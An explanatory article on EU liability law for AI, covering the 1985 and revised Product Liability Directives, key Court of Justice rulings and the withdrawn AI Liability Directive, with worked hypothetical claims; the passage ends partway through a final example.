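# The EU AI Liability Directive, the Revised Product Liability Directive and the Role of DG Justice

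## Liability law and AI before the 2022 proposals

The European Commission, which proposes EU legislation, put forward the AI Liability Directive (AILD) and the revised Product Liability Directive (revised PLD) on 28 September 2022. Both concerned compensation for harm caused by artificial intelligence. A directive requires member states to write its rules into their own law. The AILD would have made negligence easier to prove where AI had caused damage, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. The revised PLD became law in 2024. It makes manufacturers liable for defective software, including AI, whether or not they were careless, and it covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. Both proposals followed several years of argument over whether the rules for ordinary accidents and factory-made goods could deal with machines whose behaviour nobody can fully predict.

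### Two routes to compensation

A person injured by a machine in the EU can usually sue on one of two grounds. The first is fault-based liability, which each of the 27 member states defines in its own national law. In all of them, the victim must prove that someone acted wrongly, that damage occurred, and that the wrongful act or omission caused it. The victim can sue any careless person and, in principle, claim for any type of damage.

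*Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (1985), the 1985 PLD, made producers liable for damage caused by defects in their products without proof of fault. This is a form of strict liability, but the injured person must still prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public may legitimately expect, given its presentation, its foreseeable use and the time when the producer put it into circulation. The injured person can claim against the maker of the finished product, the maker of a faulty component or the importer. A supplier who cannot name the producer is liable in the producer's place.

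The 1985 PLD does not require victims to prove fault, but in return it limits what they can recover. It covers death, personal injury and damage to property that is intended for private use and mainly used that way, with a threshold of 500 ECU (the accounting unit that preceded the euro) for property damage. Claims expire ten years after the product entered circulation. A person wrongly rejected by a hiring algorithm has suffered no "damage" in this sense and must rely on national law.

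When a delivery robot knocks down a pedestrian, one company may have built the body, another written the vision software and a third supplied the training images, while a supermarket runs the fleet. To claim in negligence, the pedestrian has to identify which company was careless, say what a careful one would have done, and show that the robot would then have stopped. She can't tell from the vision model why it failed to detect her, and the defendants hold the logs. Each company can blame another, and there may have been no identifiable mistake by any of them, since the system learned its behaviour from data. In the explanatory memorandum to its proposed *AI Liability Directive* (2022), the European Commission named complexity, autonomy and opacity as the features that can make proof "difficult or prohibitively expensive", and warned that victims might give up on claiming at all.

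Under the 1985 PLD the pedestrian does not have to prove carelessness, but one collision does not establish a defect. Even a good vision system sometimes fails, so she would need evidence of how often this one does and how often people may expect it to. Two of the producer's defences also suit AI rather well. The producer is not liable if the defect probably did not exist when the product entered circulation, a natural argument for software that has since learned or received updates. It is also not liable if scientific and technical knowledge at that time could not have revealed the defect, unless the member state has excluded this defence. It was also unclear whether software counted as a product. In *VI v KRONE* (2021), the Court of Justice of the European Union set out the definition as amended in 1999, which covers "all movables" and electricity but does not mention software.

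### What the Court of Justice settled, and what it left

The Court of Justice interprets EU law when national courts ask it to, and those courts then decide the dispute. It eased the victim's burden under the 1985 PLD in two rulings and interpreted the word "product" narrowly in another.

Boston Scientific, decided in March 2015, concerned heart devices with a potential defect. The German importer had told doctors in 2005 that a sealing component in certain pacemakers might degrade and drain the battery early, as Reuters reported in *EU court rules Boston Scientific must pay pacemaker replacement surgery* (2015). Surgeons replaced the pacemakers of two patients, and their health insurer sued for the cost. According to EU Law Radar's *Case C-503/13, Boston Scientific Medizintechnik GmbH*, the insurer's expert put the risk of premature failure at 17 to 20 times the normal rate. The defence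 argued that nobody had established whether these particular devices were faulty. The Court held that where products of one group or production series have a potential defect, a court may classify all of them as defective without proof that each one is faulty. It also held that the cost of replacement surgery counted as damage.

The ruling fits software well, since every copy of a program carries the same flaw. The law firm Hunton regretted that the ruling's broad language seemed to cover all products. But in the passages quoted in Sanchez-Graells's *Don't skip a beat*, the judges relied on the vulnerability of heart patients and the "abnormal potential for damage" of such devices. The maker of a route planner would cite both to argue that the ruling did not apply to its product. The Court also did not have to consider products that change after sale, where two units of one series may stop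 behaving alike. In a companion case about defibrillators, the manufacturer had recommended switching off a magnetic function instead of replacing the device, and the Court left it to the German judges to decide whether that was enough. The same question arises whenever a developer responds to a dangerous bug by disabling a feature. Sanchez-Graells thought it unwise to tie damages to the manufacturer's own advice, because doctors might then avoid surgery that the manufacturer had not recommended.

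In *N. W and Others v Sanofi Pasteur MSD and Others* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that national courts may infer both defect and causation from "serious, specific and consistent" evidence if a defect appears to be the most plausible explanation. Mr W, a Frenchman, received a hepatitis B vaccine between late 1998 and mid-1999, fell ill in August 1999 and was diagnosed with multiple sclerosis in November 2000. The Paris appeal court dismissed the family's claim because no scientific consensus linked the vaccine to the disease. The Court of Justice held that relevant evidence could include the short interval before the illness, the absence of any family history and a significant number of similar reported cases.

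Someone harmed by AI could use the same method, though less easily than Mr W's family, because vaccine injuries leave a record of comparable cases, while a single wrong output from a model that its developer has since altered may leave none. The ruling allows courts to draw this kind of inference but does not oblige them to, and Drozdowska notes in a joint commentary on the case that national law still sets the standard of proof. The Court also held that neither national legislatures nor national courts may treat causation as automatically established once certain predetermined facts are present. A country that wanted such a rule for opaque software, within product liability, could therefore not enact it alone, and the EU would have to change the directive.

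On 31 December 2016 an Austrian newspaper published a herbalist's advice to leave grated horseradish on aching joints for two to five hours, when he should have written minutes. A reader left it on her ankle for about three hours and suffered a toxic skin reaction. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in its *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021) that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was a service, the newspaper was only its medium, and the error was not one of the newspaper's inherent characteristics. Claims based on fault or contract remained possible.

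Lawyers have drawn different lessons from this for software. Mantrov (2023), in *Newspaper Advice That Causes Damage Is Not Covered*, sets aside the question of devices with digital content and concludes that a program is not a movable and so falls outside the 1985 PLD. On his reading, if faulty code in a heating appliance burns a house down, neither the appliance maker nor the developer is liable under the directive. That goes further than the judgment requires. The code determines what the appliance does, so one can fairly call it an inherent characteristic, unlike horseradish advice, which has nothing to do with how a newspaper works.

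Chatbots are a harder case because their output looks like advice. In *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026), the European Law Institute (ELI), an independent body of legal scholars and practitioners, argues that the Krone exclusion should apply if a platform merely displays a user's mistaken horseradish recipe. It should not apply if the platform's AI composes the recipe from various sources, because the system's own functioning has then caused the injury. The institute was writing about the revised PLD, and its view does not bind courts, but Krone, a dispute over a printed newspaper, could not settle the case of a recipe composed by AI.

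### From robots to AI, 2017 to 2021

Parliament began pressing for new law well before Krone. The European Parliament's study *European civil law rules in robotics* records that the legal affairs committee, JURI, set up a working group in 2015, which produced a draft on 31 May 2016. Mady Delvaux, a Luxembourg member, guided the text through Parliament. The resulting resolution, the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), asked the Commission to propose legislation, which Parliament cannot do itself. Members argued that the traditional rules would not suffice where a robot made autonomous decisions, because those rules would not identify who should pay. They also asserted that the 1985 PLD could cover only manufacturing defects in robots. That is doubtful, because the directive's test of expected safety contains no such restriction and can apply equally to a bad design.

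The resolution left the Commission to choose between strict liability and a "risk management" approach, which places liability on whoever is best able to minimise the risk. Members favoured compulsory insurance, similar to motor insurance, with a fund for uninsured harm. They also asked the Commission to explore, "in the long run", giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots the status of "electronic persons", which would make the robots responsible for making good the damage they cause.

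That last item, one sub-paragraph in a long list of options, drew most of the attention. Nathalie Nevejans, who wrote the 2016 study for JURI, had already advised against legal personality for robots. In April 2018 more than 150 specialists in AI, robotics, law and ethics opposed it in an open letter to the Commission. They thought the idea overestimated what robots could do and owed too much to science fiction. They also rejected the available legal models. Giving a robot the status of a natural person would give it human rights, which they considered unacceptable. A robot with a status like a company's would need people to represent and direct it, and a trust would need a human trustee. Critics also feared that manufacturers would use the new status to escape their own responsibility.

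Supporters answered that they were proposing a legal device, comparable to the personality of companies, and not claiming that robots resemble humans. The resolution's wording supports them, since it asks only for the option to be examined and elsewhere places responsibility, at the present stage, on "a human and not a robot". But the critics had the stronger practical argument. A robot owns only what people pay in on its behalf, so any compensation would come from the insurance and funds that the resolution proposed separately, neither of which requires personhood.

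The Commission's May 2018 evaluation of the 1985 PLD found at least 798 claims under the directive between 2000 and 2016. This count necessarily misses many private settlements, and it is little guide to AI specifically, since few of the products in those disputes can have involved it. The Commission judged the law still useful on the whole, but found that consumers had difficulty proving defect and causation for complex products, and that it was unclear how "product", "producer" and "defect" applied to digital technology.

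In November 2019, an expert group convened by the Commission gave more concrete advice. It recommended strict liability for operators of technology that exposes the public to an increased risk of harm, such as AI-driven robots in public spaces. It also said that producers should be liable for defects that emerge after sale, as long as they control the updates. The experts wanted a duty to log data where appropriate, and the burden of proof would shift against a party that failed to keep or share the logs. They also recommended compulsory insurance for some of the riskier uses. They saw no need for electronic personhood, because existing persons or organisations could be held responsible for the harm.

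On 19 February 2020 the Commission published its White Paper on AI together with a report on safety and liability. The report discussed the problems of opacity, autonomy and long supply chains, and the Commission sought views on easing the burden of proof and on strict liability with insurance for AI applications that pose particular risks. The Commission's motives were economic as well as protective. In a 2020 survey that it later cited, companies that planned to use AI but had not started named liability as their most relevant external obstacle (43%).

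Parliament went further on 20 October 2020, in a resolution led by the German conservative Axel Voss, with a complete draft regulation attached. Operators of high-risk AI systems would be strictly liable except in cases of force majeure, and would have to carry insurance. "Operator" included both the business that runs a system and the one that provides continuing technical support and data in the background, a distinction already present in the 2019 expert report. Compensation would be capped at €2 million for death or injury, and at €1 million for property damage or for serious immaterial harm that led to verifiable economic loss. For all other AI, liability would depend on fault, but the operator would have to prove that it had taken due care. Victims would not have to show a defect, as they do under the 1985 PLD, but their individual awards would be capped. The PLD has no such cap; it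 only allows member states to limit a producer's total liability for identical defective items, to no less than 70 million ECU.

The European Law Institute (ELI) concentrated on product liability. In early 2021 it published guiding principles on adapting the 1985 Product Liability Directive (PLD) to digital goods, and in June 2022 it followed them with a full draft directive. By the ELI's own account, this work "visibly inspired and informed" the Commission's proposal for the revised PLD, and the ELI had shared much of the material informally with the EU institutions. Its suggestion of a harmonised liability for breaches of EU product safety law, separate from liability for defects, was not adopted.

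### Which department did what

Different Commission departments led the two directives. DG GROW, the department for the internal market and industry, was responsible for product liability and led the revised PLD under Thierry Breton, the internal market commissioner. Its website still hosts the Commission's public page, *Liability for defective products*. DG JUST, the Directorate-General for Justice and Consumers, led the AILD under Didier Reynders, the justice commissioner, after preparing a comparative study of national liability law for AI in 2021. The departments worked closely together and held a single public consultation on both subjects, which opened in October 2021.

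## The 2022 AI Liability Directive proposal and the dispute over its design

DG JUST had very few real disputes to learn from when it prepared the AILD. Most of the AI systems for which ordinary liability rules were most likely to fail were not yet on the market, and the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022) could cite no court case in which the expected problems had arisen. The department relied instead on commissioned studies, a survey of more than 8,000 citizens and a public consultation.

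### The evidence behind the proposal

The consultation ran from 18 October 2021 to 10 January 2022 and drew 233 responses on AI, about 40% from EU citizens and another 40% from companies and business associations. Among citizens, 90% would let courts presume causation where an AI provider had breached its safety obligations. Among businesses, 30% agreed and 41% disagreed. More than half of the businesses still accepted that people harmed by AI might sometimes have less protection than other victims. Businesses objected mainly to the stronger remedies, and 63% rejected a shift of the burden of proof.

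Strict liability divided the respondents further. Among citizens, 77% wanted a fully harmonised regime, while the seven consumer organisations preferred an EU minimum that member states could exceed. Among businesses, 70% opposed such a minimum, but only 42% opposed full harmonisation. These percentages can't represent European opinion, because respondents chose to take part and 91 of them were in Germany. Most of the governments that would have to negotiate the directive expressed no firm position.

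The Commission compared three options. The first eased the burden of proof, and the second, more ambitious option added strict liability for professionals who operate especially risky AI, such as autonomous drones or vehicles, with or without compulsory insurance. The Commission chose the third, a compromise that eased the burden of proof immediately and left strict liability to a later review.

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of the Commission's impact assessments, saw no difference in substance between this compromise and easier proof alone, since the Commission can review any law later. In response, the Commission gave the two options equal scores but still preferred the compromise, partly because the later review responded to Parliament's 2020 request for strict liability. The proposal described the Board's verdict as a "positive opinion with comments", but the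 wording in the European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2022) was "positive with reservations".

The Commission predicted that the directive would add between €500 million and €1.1 billion to the EU's AI market in 2025. It based this on a study by the consultancy Deloitte, which examined six uses of AI, including delivery robots, medical diagnosis and robot lawnmowers. Deloitte estimated that common liability rules would raise the production value of the affected cross-border trade by 5 to 7%. The Commission applied the lower figure, 5%, to the part of the overall 2025 AI market that it expected legal uncertainty and fragmentation to affect. Dividing the predicted gains by 5% puts that part at roughly €10 billion in the low scenario and €22 billion in the high one.

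There are good reasons to distrust the €500 million estimate. Deloitte had modelled easier proof together with strict liability, and the Commission then left strict liability out. The Commission acknowledged the mismatch but argued that most of the benefit came from legal certainty, which easier proof would also deliver. That assumption is generous, because the directive would have left 27 national definitions of fault and damage in place. The estimate is also for 2025, by which time the directive could hardly have changed the market, because member states would have had two years to transpose it. The Commission's Joint Research Centre did model easier proof on its own and found a welfare gain of €30 million to €54 million, but its study covered robot vacuum cleaners. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2022) conceded that there was not enough data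 to quantify the effects. The €500 million figure therefore shows little more than that the Commission expected a modest benefit.

### What the articles would have changed

The AILD changed how claimants could prove a fault-based claim outside contract, but created no new right to compensation. Member states could keep rules that were more generous to victims. Individuals, companies, and insurers or heirs who had taken over a victim's claim could all use the directive.

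Article 3 dealt with access to evidence. A person who suspected that a high-risk AI system had harmed them had to ask the provider or user for the relevant evidence first. If refused, they could ask a court to order disclosure before suing, if they presented enough facts and evidence to make a claim plausible. Once a lawsuit had begun, the court could also order disclosure from a provider or user who was not being sued, but only if the claimant had first made all proportionate attempts to get the evidence from the defendant. Judges had to limit the order to what was necessary and proportionate, and to protect trade secrets.

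If a defendant disobeyed the order, the court would presume that the defendant had breached the relevant duty of care unless the defendant proved otherwise. This sanction would not apply to a refusal made before a court order or to a company that was not a defendant.

Article 4 dealt with causation. Suppose a supermarket sends out its delivery robot in heavy snow, although the instructions forbid it, and the robot hits a pedestrian. She would normally have to prove that the supermarket's breach made the robot fail to stop, and that this failure injured her. Article 4 would have helped her only with the first of these, and she would still have had to prove the second.

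Even this limited help came with three conditions:

- The claimant had to establish a fault, meaning a breach of a duty directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred. A breach that the court presumed under Article 3 was enough.
- It had to be reasonably likely, in the circumstances, that the fault had influenced the system's output or its failure to produce one.
- The claimant had to prove that the output, or the lack of one, gave rise to the damage.

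Failure to register a system with an authority would not trigger the presumption of causation, because registration does not prevent physical injury. The defendant could rebut the presumption, for example by showing that its fault could not have caused the damage. The rules varied by defendant and system.

| Defendant | Fault that the claimant had to establish | Further limit on the presumption |
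|---|---|---|
| Provider of a high-risk system | Breach of AI Act requirements on data quality, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and security, or corrective action | None if the provider showed that the claimant had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise |
| Professional user of a high-risk system | Ignoring the instructions, failing to monitor or suspend the system, or feeding it irrelevant data; the recitals also allowed for other duties of care | Same as for the provider |
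| Provider or professional user of any other AI system | Breach of a duty of care under EU or national law | Only if the court found it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove the link |
| Private individual | Breach of a duty of care | Only if the person materially interfered with the system's operating conditions, or failed to set them when required and able to do so |

Article 5 postponed the larger decision of whether operators of certain systems should be strictly liable and whether they needed insurance. The Commission would report on both questions five years after the transposition deadline, about seven years after the directive entered into force. The Commission argued that the products that might justify such rules were not yet widely available, and insurers had asked for time to collect claims data. The delay would have produced accident reports, but little experience of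 strict liability claims outside the countries that already allowed them.

### A rejected job applicant

Suppose an employer uses a system that scores job applications and automatically rejects the lowest-scoring ones. The developer trained it on ten years of hiring decisions that favoured men, and it marks down applicants for career breaks. A woman who meets every listed requirement is rejected within minutes. The AI Act classifies such recruitment systems as high-risk.

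Without the AILD, she can sue the employer under EU equality law, which already requires the employer to disprove discrimination once she has shown facts that suggest it. Those facts are hard to find because she sees only her own rejection. To sue the developer, she has to prove under national negligence law that it was careless in choosing or checking its data, that this lowered her score, and that the score caused a loss for which national law gives compensation. The evidence is on the developer's and the employer's servers. Legal experts consulted for the impact assessment estimated that technical expertise costs an average of €4,149 more in an AI case than in an ordinary one.

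Under the AILD, she would ask the developer for its training-data records and the employer for its logs, and go to court if they refused. Her qualifications and the speed of the rejection might make her claim plausible enough for a court to order disclosure, although judges could differ on that. If the records showed that the developer had never checked the data for bias, she could argue that it had breached the AI Act's data-quality requirements. If she had already sued the developer and it defied the disclosure order, the court would presume the breach. A judge would probably find it reasonably likely that biased data had affected her score, and would then presume that it had. The developer could respond by running her application through a corrected version of the system and showing that she would still have failed.

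The rejected applicant would still have to prove that the rejection caused her damage. If 300 people applied and the post went to someone with far more experience, she may have lost only a small chance of the job. National law determines whether she can be compensated for that lost chance or for the insult of discrimination. The European Commission estimated that easier proof would save a claimant about €2,000 per case, but her claim might still cost more than it brings in.

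Her case also depends on recital 15 in the preamble, which excluded damage from a human decision where the AI had only supplied information or advice. If a recruiter looked at her score and rejected her, the directive would not help her. The European Commission reasoned that a human act then explains the damage, so proof is no harder than usual. This is too optimistic, because a recruiter with 300 ranked applications may never open the ones at the bottom, and the applicant still needs to find out why the system ranked her there. The exclusion also fitted badly with the AI Act, which requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. An employer that had a recruiter confirm every rejection might have moved the claim outside the directive.

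### Dependence on the AI Act

The proposal took its definitions of AI system, high-risk system, provider and user from the AI Act, along with the main duties whose breach counted as fault. This made sense because the AI Act requires companies to keep records on high-risk systems but gives victims no right to see them, and the proposal's Article 3 would have given them that right. However, the AI Act was still a draft in 2022, so the proposal was full of bracketed references to a law that could change.

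A victim's rights also depended on a classification designed for regulators. Someone injured by a system outside the high-risk category could not get a disclosure order under Article 3, however serious the injury. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2023), which advises the EU institutions on privacy, recommended extending the disclosure rules and the presumption of causation to all AI systems.

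In July 2024 the European Commission sent national governments a version of the proposal that matched the final AI Act. It replaced "user" with "deployer" and renumbered many references. The 2022 text had treated feeding a system irrelevant data as a fault, and the update added a requirement that the data be "sufficiently representative". It also listed failure to monitor or suspend a system as a separate breach, although the 2022 text had already covered this. The update added nothing specific on general-purpose AI models, which underlie chatbots and many other products, though the AI Act by then had a chapter on them. It was unclear, for example, whether the developer of a model underlying a recruitment company's product would have to disclose anything to a rejected applicant.

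### Fault or strict liability

Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, called the AILD and the revised PLD a "half-hearted approach". He considered the contrast between the fault-based AILD and the strict-liability PLD largely fictional because, for software, the PLD's test of expected safety can come close to a test of what a careful developer would have done. Hacker wanted one regulation in place of the two directives, with genuine strict liability for some high-risk systems. He also objected to using the AI Act's high-risk category, which mixes dangers to society with dangers to individuals.

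The tests for defect and fault overlap, but they give different results when a careful developer releases a dangerous product. That developer is usually liable under product liability law but would not have been under the AILD.

Hacker also wrote the complementary impact assessment for Parliament's research service, which was published on 19 September 2024 according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published results of complementary impact assessment on the Proposal for a Directive*. The assessment criticised the Commission for examining too few options and for a thin cost-benefit analysis of strict liability. It recommended a regulation, which would apply directly without transposition. This law would also cover general-purpose AI, other "high-impact" systems and ordinary software, and would mix strict with fault-based liability. Because Hacker wrote both works, they are not independent verdicts.

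The Commission's own figures support the complaint about strict liability. It estimated that making proof easier would raise liability insurance premiums across the EU by €5.35 million to €16.1 million a year. Adding strict liability for the riskiest systems would bring the increase to at most €26.84 million, and also requiring insurance would bring it to at most €37.57 million. These sums are small for the whole EU and do not explain why the Commission held back. Its better argument was that nobody could yet define precisely enough which systems strict liability should cover. It also expected political resistance.

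The case for a regulation is weaker. It would spare businesses 27 national transpositions, but the same claim could still succeed in France and fail in Germany as long as national law defines fault and damage. Harmonising those concepts for AI alone would give each country one law of negligence for AI and another for everything else. The law firm Wiggin reports in *European Economic and Social Committee (EESC) publishes opinion on EU Commission’s Proposal* that the committee, an advisory body of employers, workers and civil society groups, accepted minimum harmonisation as the best way forward but feared that courts would interpret the rules differently.

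Andrea Bertolini, an Italian private law scholar, went further in a July 2025 study for JURI, published after the Commission had announced the AILD's withdrawal (European Parliament, 2025). He advocated strict liability for high-risk systems, with a single operator answerable to the victim. The job applicant would then not have had to work out which of several companies had been careless, though she would still have had to argue over what she had lost. The operator would also need a workable right to recover money from whoever caused the problem, or a small employer might have to pay for a large developer's mistake.

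Defenders of fault-based liability, including the Commission, appeal to equal treatment. If strict liability applied to every AI system, someone harmed by AI would often be better off than someone who suffered the same harm from an older technology. This is a fair objection to strict liability for all AI, but it is weaker where software replaces an employee. In many European legal systems, an employer must pay for harm caused by an employee's carelessness even if the employer itself did nothing wrong. When software makes the same mistake, there may be no careless person, and in that case automation reduces what the employer owes.

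The other main objection concerns innovation. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2023) listed a possible detrimental effect on innovation among the doubts about the proposal, and the Commission thought that strict liability for all AI would discourage investment. This objection is weak against strict liability with capped damages for a short list of dangerous machines, as in Parliament's 2020 resolution. It is stronger for general-purpose models, because one faulty model can make the same error for thousands of users on the same day, and insurers prefer losses that do not occur at the same time.

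The Commission also made the opposite argument, that better protection for victims would increase trust and therefore sales. In the consultation, 135 of 227 respondents agreed that outdated liability rules might damage trust in AI. Businesses had the most to gain from extra sales, but 49 of 85 did not agree.

### Liability as a deterrent

The proposal was also meant to improve safety. According to the European Commission, liability rules provide "an economic incentive to comply with safety rules". A company that expects to pay for accidents will spend money on preventing them, as long as prevention is cheaper. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) goes further, proposing liability as the key mechanism for regulating AI, since firms would then need to know what went into their systems and how to retrain them after a breach.

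Bertolini favoured strict liability but was more sceptical that liability rules deter harm. In the heading of his section on deterrence, he stresses "the importance of reputation (not liability rules)", and he treats compensation as a separate aim. Reputation probably disciplines a carmaker whose vehicles crash in public, but it is less likely to discipline the developer of a recruitment system, because rejected applicants rarely learn who developed it.

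Fault and strict liability give developers different incentives to take precautions. Under a fault rule, a developer avoids paying by meeting the required standard, and for providers of high-risk systems the AILD tied that standard to a short list of AI Act requirements. Precautions beyond the list would not have helped them defend a claim under the directive. Under strict liability, a developer also pays for accidents that happen even though it met the standard, so it has a reason to look for safety measures that no regulator has thought of, or to keep a risky product off the market.

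The incentive may have been weak. The Commission expected no substantial rise in lawsuits and reassured businesses that insurance would limit their costs to the premium. An extra €16 million a year, spread over the EU's AI businesses, was unlikely to change how any of them trained a model. The deterrent could have been strong only if the Commission had underestimated the cost to businesses. Insurers could have strengthened it by charging careless firms more, but the Commission expected them to lack good data at first.

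Disclosure might have achieved more than damages, because a developer who knows that a judge may read its records on training data has a reason to check the data properly, even if it never loses a case. But the disclosure rules covered only high-risk systems, so the developers of most chatbots would not have had that reason.

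## The revised Product Liability Directive, from proposal to application

The revised PLD became law in just over two years. National governments agreed their negotiating position in the Council of the EU in June 2023. The European Parliament (2024) worked from a joint report by JURI and IMCO, its committee on the internal market and consumer protection. Negotiators reached a deal on 14 December 2023, government representatives confirmed it on 24 January 2024, and Parliament approved the text on 12 March. The directive appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 18 November 2024. The Commission had proposed applying the rules 12 months after entry into force, according to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* (2022), but the period in the final text is 24 months.

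### What the negotiators changed

The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) shows how the agreed wording differs from the Commission's version. The Commission had already treated software as a product, and the negotiators added an explicit reference to software supplied as an online service. The Commission had also excluded source code as "pure information", and the negotiators extended this exclusion to information in general, including the content of e-books and media files.

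The Commission's preamble had exempted free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, and the negotiators wrote this exemption into Article 2. They also explained that contributing code, or posting it in an open repository, does not normally put a product on the market. A company that builds such code into a commercial product is liable for defects in that code, but the volunteers who wrote it are not.

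The directive still covers psychological harm but describes it more strictly. The preamble now refers to damage that is certified by a doctor, affects the victim's general state of health and could require treatment. Distress after an insulting exchange with a chatbot would not meet that test, but diagnosed depression might.

Businesses also won two smaller concessions. The deal makes a manufacturer responsible for another company's digital service only if it at least consented to the service's connection with its product, whereas the Commission's draft could have made it responsible merely for recommending the service. The negotiators excluded data used even partly for work from compensation because they feared too many lawsuits.

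The rule for technically complex cases, by contrast, became more favourable to claimants. The Commission's proposal required them to show that the product had contributed to the damage before a court could presume a defect, but the final text drops that condition. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, had wanted the burden of proof reversed, but the directive does not reverse it.

The negotiators also deleted the preamble's reference to the AILD, more than a year before the Commission announced the withdrawal of the proposal. They may simply have wanted to avoid citing a law that did not yet exist.

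### Software as a product, and when it is defective

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) defines a product as any movable item and expressly includes software, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. This settles the doubt about software that existed under the 1985 PLD. The provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. As in the Krone ruling, information is not a product, so bad advice in an e-book still does not make it defective. The directive does not specify whether this exclusion covers a chatbot's advice.

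A digital service counts as a component if the product needs it to perform one of its functions and the manufacturer controls it. Live traffic data in a navigation system is one example. Internet access is not a component, but a product that becomes dangerous when the connection drops may be defective.

The directive exempts open-source software only outside commercial activity. It covers developers who charge for their software or who take personal data for purposes other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. It also covers businesses that give products away free as part of their commercial activity.

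Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, and the article lists several that matter for AI: the product's ability to keep learning after sale, the foreseeable effect that connected products may have on it, and its cybersecurity. The preamble to the *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council on liability* (2024) adds that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable when that behaviour causes harm. The manufacturer cannot avoid liability by arguing that nobody programmed the behaviour or by listing every conceivable failure in the instructions.

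Releasing a safer version of a product does not by itself make the old version defective. Otherwise every security update would be an admission of liability, and companies would have a reason to withhold updates.

The preamble adopts a narrower version of the rule in Boston Scientific. It allows a court to find a product defective without examining it if the product belongs to the same series as one "already proven to be defective", whereas the Court of Justice had required only a potential defect in the series. The preamble also links the rule to products with especially high safety expectations, such as life-sustaining medical devices, so the maker of an ordinary app can still argue that the rule does not apply.

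### Who pays

Under Article 8, the victim can sue the manufacturer of the product and the manufacturer of a defective component, such as the AI model inside it. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. If neither exists in the EU, the company that stores and ships the goods is liable. A shop is liable only if none of these companies can be identified in the EU and the shop fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of her request. The same applies to an online marketplace that leads an average consumer to think that it, or a trader under its control, is the seller.

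Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, also counts as a manufacturer. Product safety law defines which modifications are substantial. Where it sets no threshold, a modification is substantial if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that was not foreseen in the original risk assessment, and also creates a new hazard, changes the existing one or increases the risk.

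A company that refits pavement delivery robots to drive on roads, without the maker's consent, will probably meet both tests. It can escape liability only for damage related to parts that it left unchanged. A company that only repairs the robots does not take on this role.

An update or an AI system's continuous learning can be a substantial modification, and the modified product counts as new from the moment of the change. This could bring a device sold before December 2026 under the revised PLD, but a routine bug fix would not. It is much harder to say when a system that learns a little every day has become a new product.

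Companies liable for the same damage are jointly liable, so the victim can claim full compensation from any one of them, and that company can then seek shares from the others. A company that buys software from a small firm can agree not to seek a share from that firm. Contracts cannot limit the victim's compensation, and member states can no longer cap a manufacturer's total liability. A hacker's involvement does not reduce the manufacturer's liability, but the victim's own negligence may.

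### Disclosure and the presumptions

The claimant must still prove the damage, the defect and the causal link. Under Article 9, once she has sued and presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. The defendant may have to compile new documents from its data, and the court can require it to present them in an understandable form. Defendants can also obtain evidence from claimants, and courts must protect trade secrets.

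Under the revised PLD, unlike the AILD, national law governs disclosure before a lawsuit and disclosure from companies that have not been sued. But the directive's own disclosure rule covers every product, not only high-risk AI.

Article 10 then obliges courts to presume part of the case in five situations:

| The court presumes | If |
|---|---|
| A defect | The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as required |
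| A defect | The claimant shows that the product breached a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent the kind of damage she suffered |
| A defect | The claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances |
| A causal link | The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect |
| A defect, a causal link or both | Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the claimant shows that what she needs to prove is likely |

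The defendant can rebut each presumption. Even so, Article 10 goes beyond the Sanofi ruling, which only permitted such inferences.

The last row of the table matters most for AI. The preamble mentions machine learning as a source of complexity, and a claimant does not have to explain how the system works or why that makes her case hard to prove. She only has to argue that proof is excessively difficult and then show that a defect or causal link is likely. This helps her greatly in countries that normally demand a high degree of probability, but much less in Ireland, where claimants already win if their version is more likely than not.

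In most cases the presumptions do not reverse the burden of proof, although Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, a commentary by a law firm that advises businesses, reports that Sweden regards them as a "de facto" reversal. The complexity rule doesn't help a claimant who can't show that a defect is likely, and the preamble expressly states the aim of avoiding a reversal.

### Defences and time limits

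Article 11 keeps the 1985 PLD's defence for defects that probably arose after sale, but removes it where the defect comes from software, a related service, a substantial modification or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. The manufacturer has control if it can supply updates itself or through someone else. It may therefore remain responsible after announcing the end of support if it could still send a patch. The manufacturer is liable if the lack of an update leaves the product unsafe and someone is hurt, although the directive does not create a duty to issue updates.

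The revised directive also keeps the development risk defence, which applies when the most advanced knowledge could not have revealed a defect. Article 11 refers to knowledge at the time of sale "or" during the period when the manufacturer controls the product, and a manufacturer would naturally choose the earlier date. One recital mentions only the period of control. Using only that period makes better sense, because a company that can still correct a flaw has little claim to be excused once researchers have found it.

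A victim must sue within three years of when she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Her right expires ten years after the product reached the market, or after 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period, but an ordinary update does not. The owner of a device sold in 2027 could therefore lose her claim in 2037, even if the manufacturer is still updating it and a later update injures her.

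### A fire caused by an update

A woman buys an AI heating controller in 2027 and connects it to her boiler. In 2029 the manufacturer sends out a faulty update, the controller overheats the boiler, and a fire starts. The fire burns her and destroys her furniture, family photos and a server she uses only for work.

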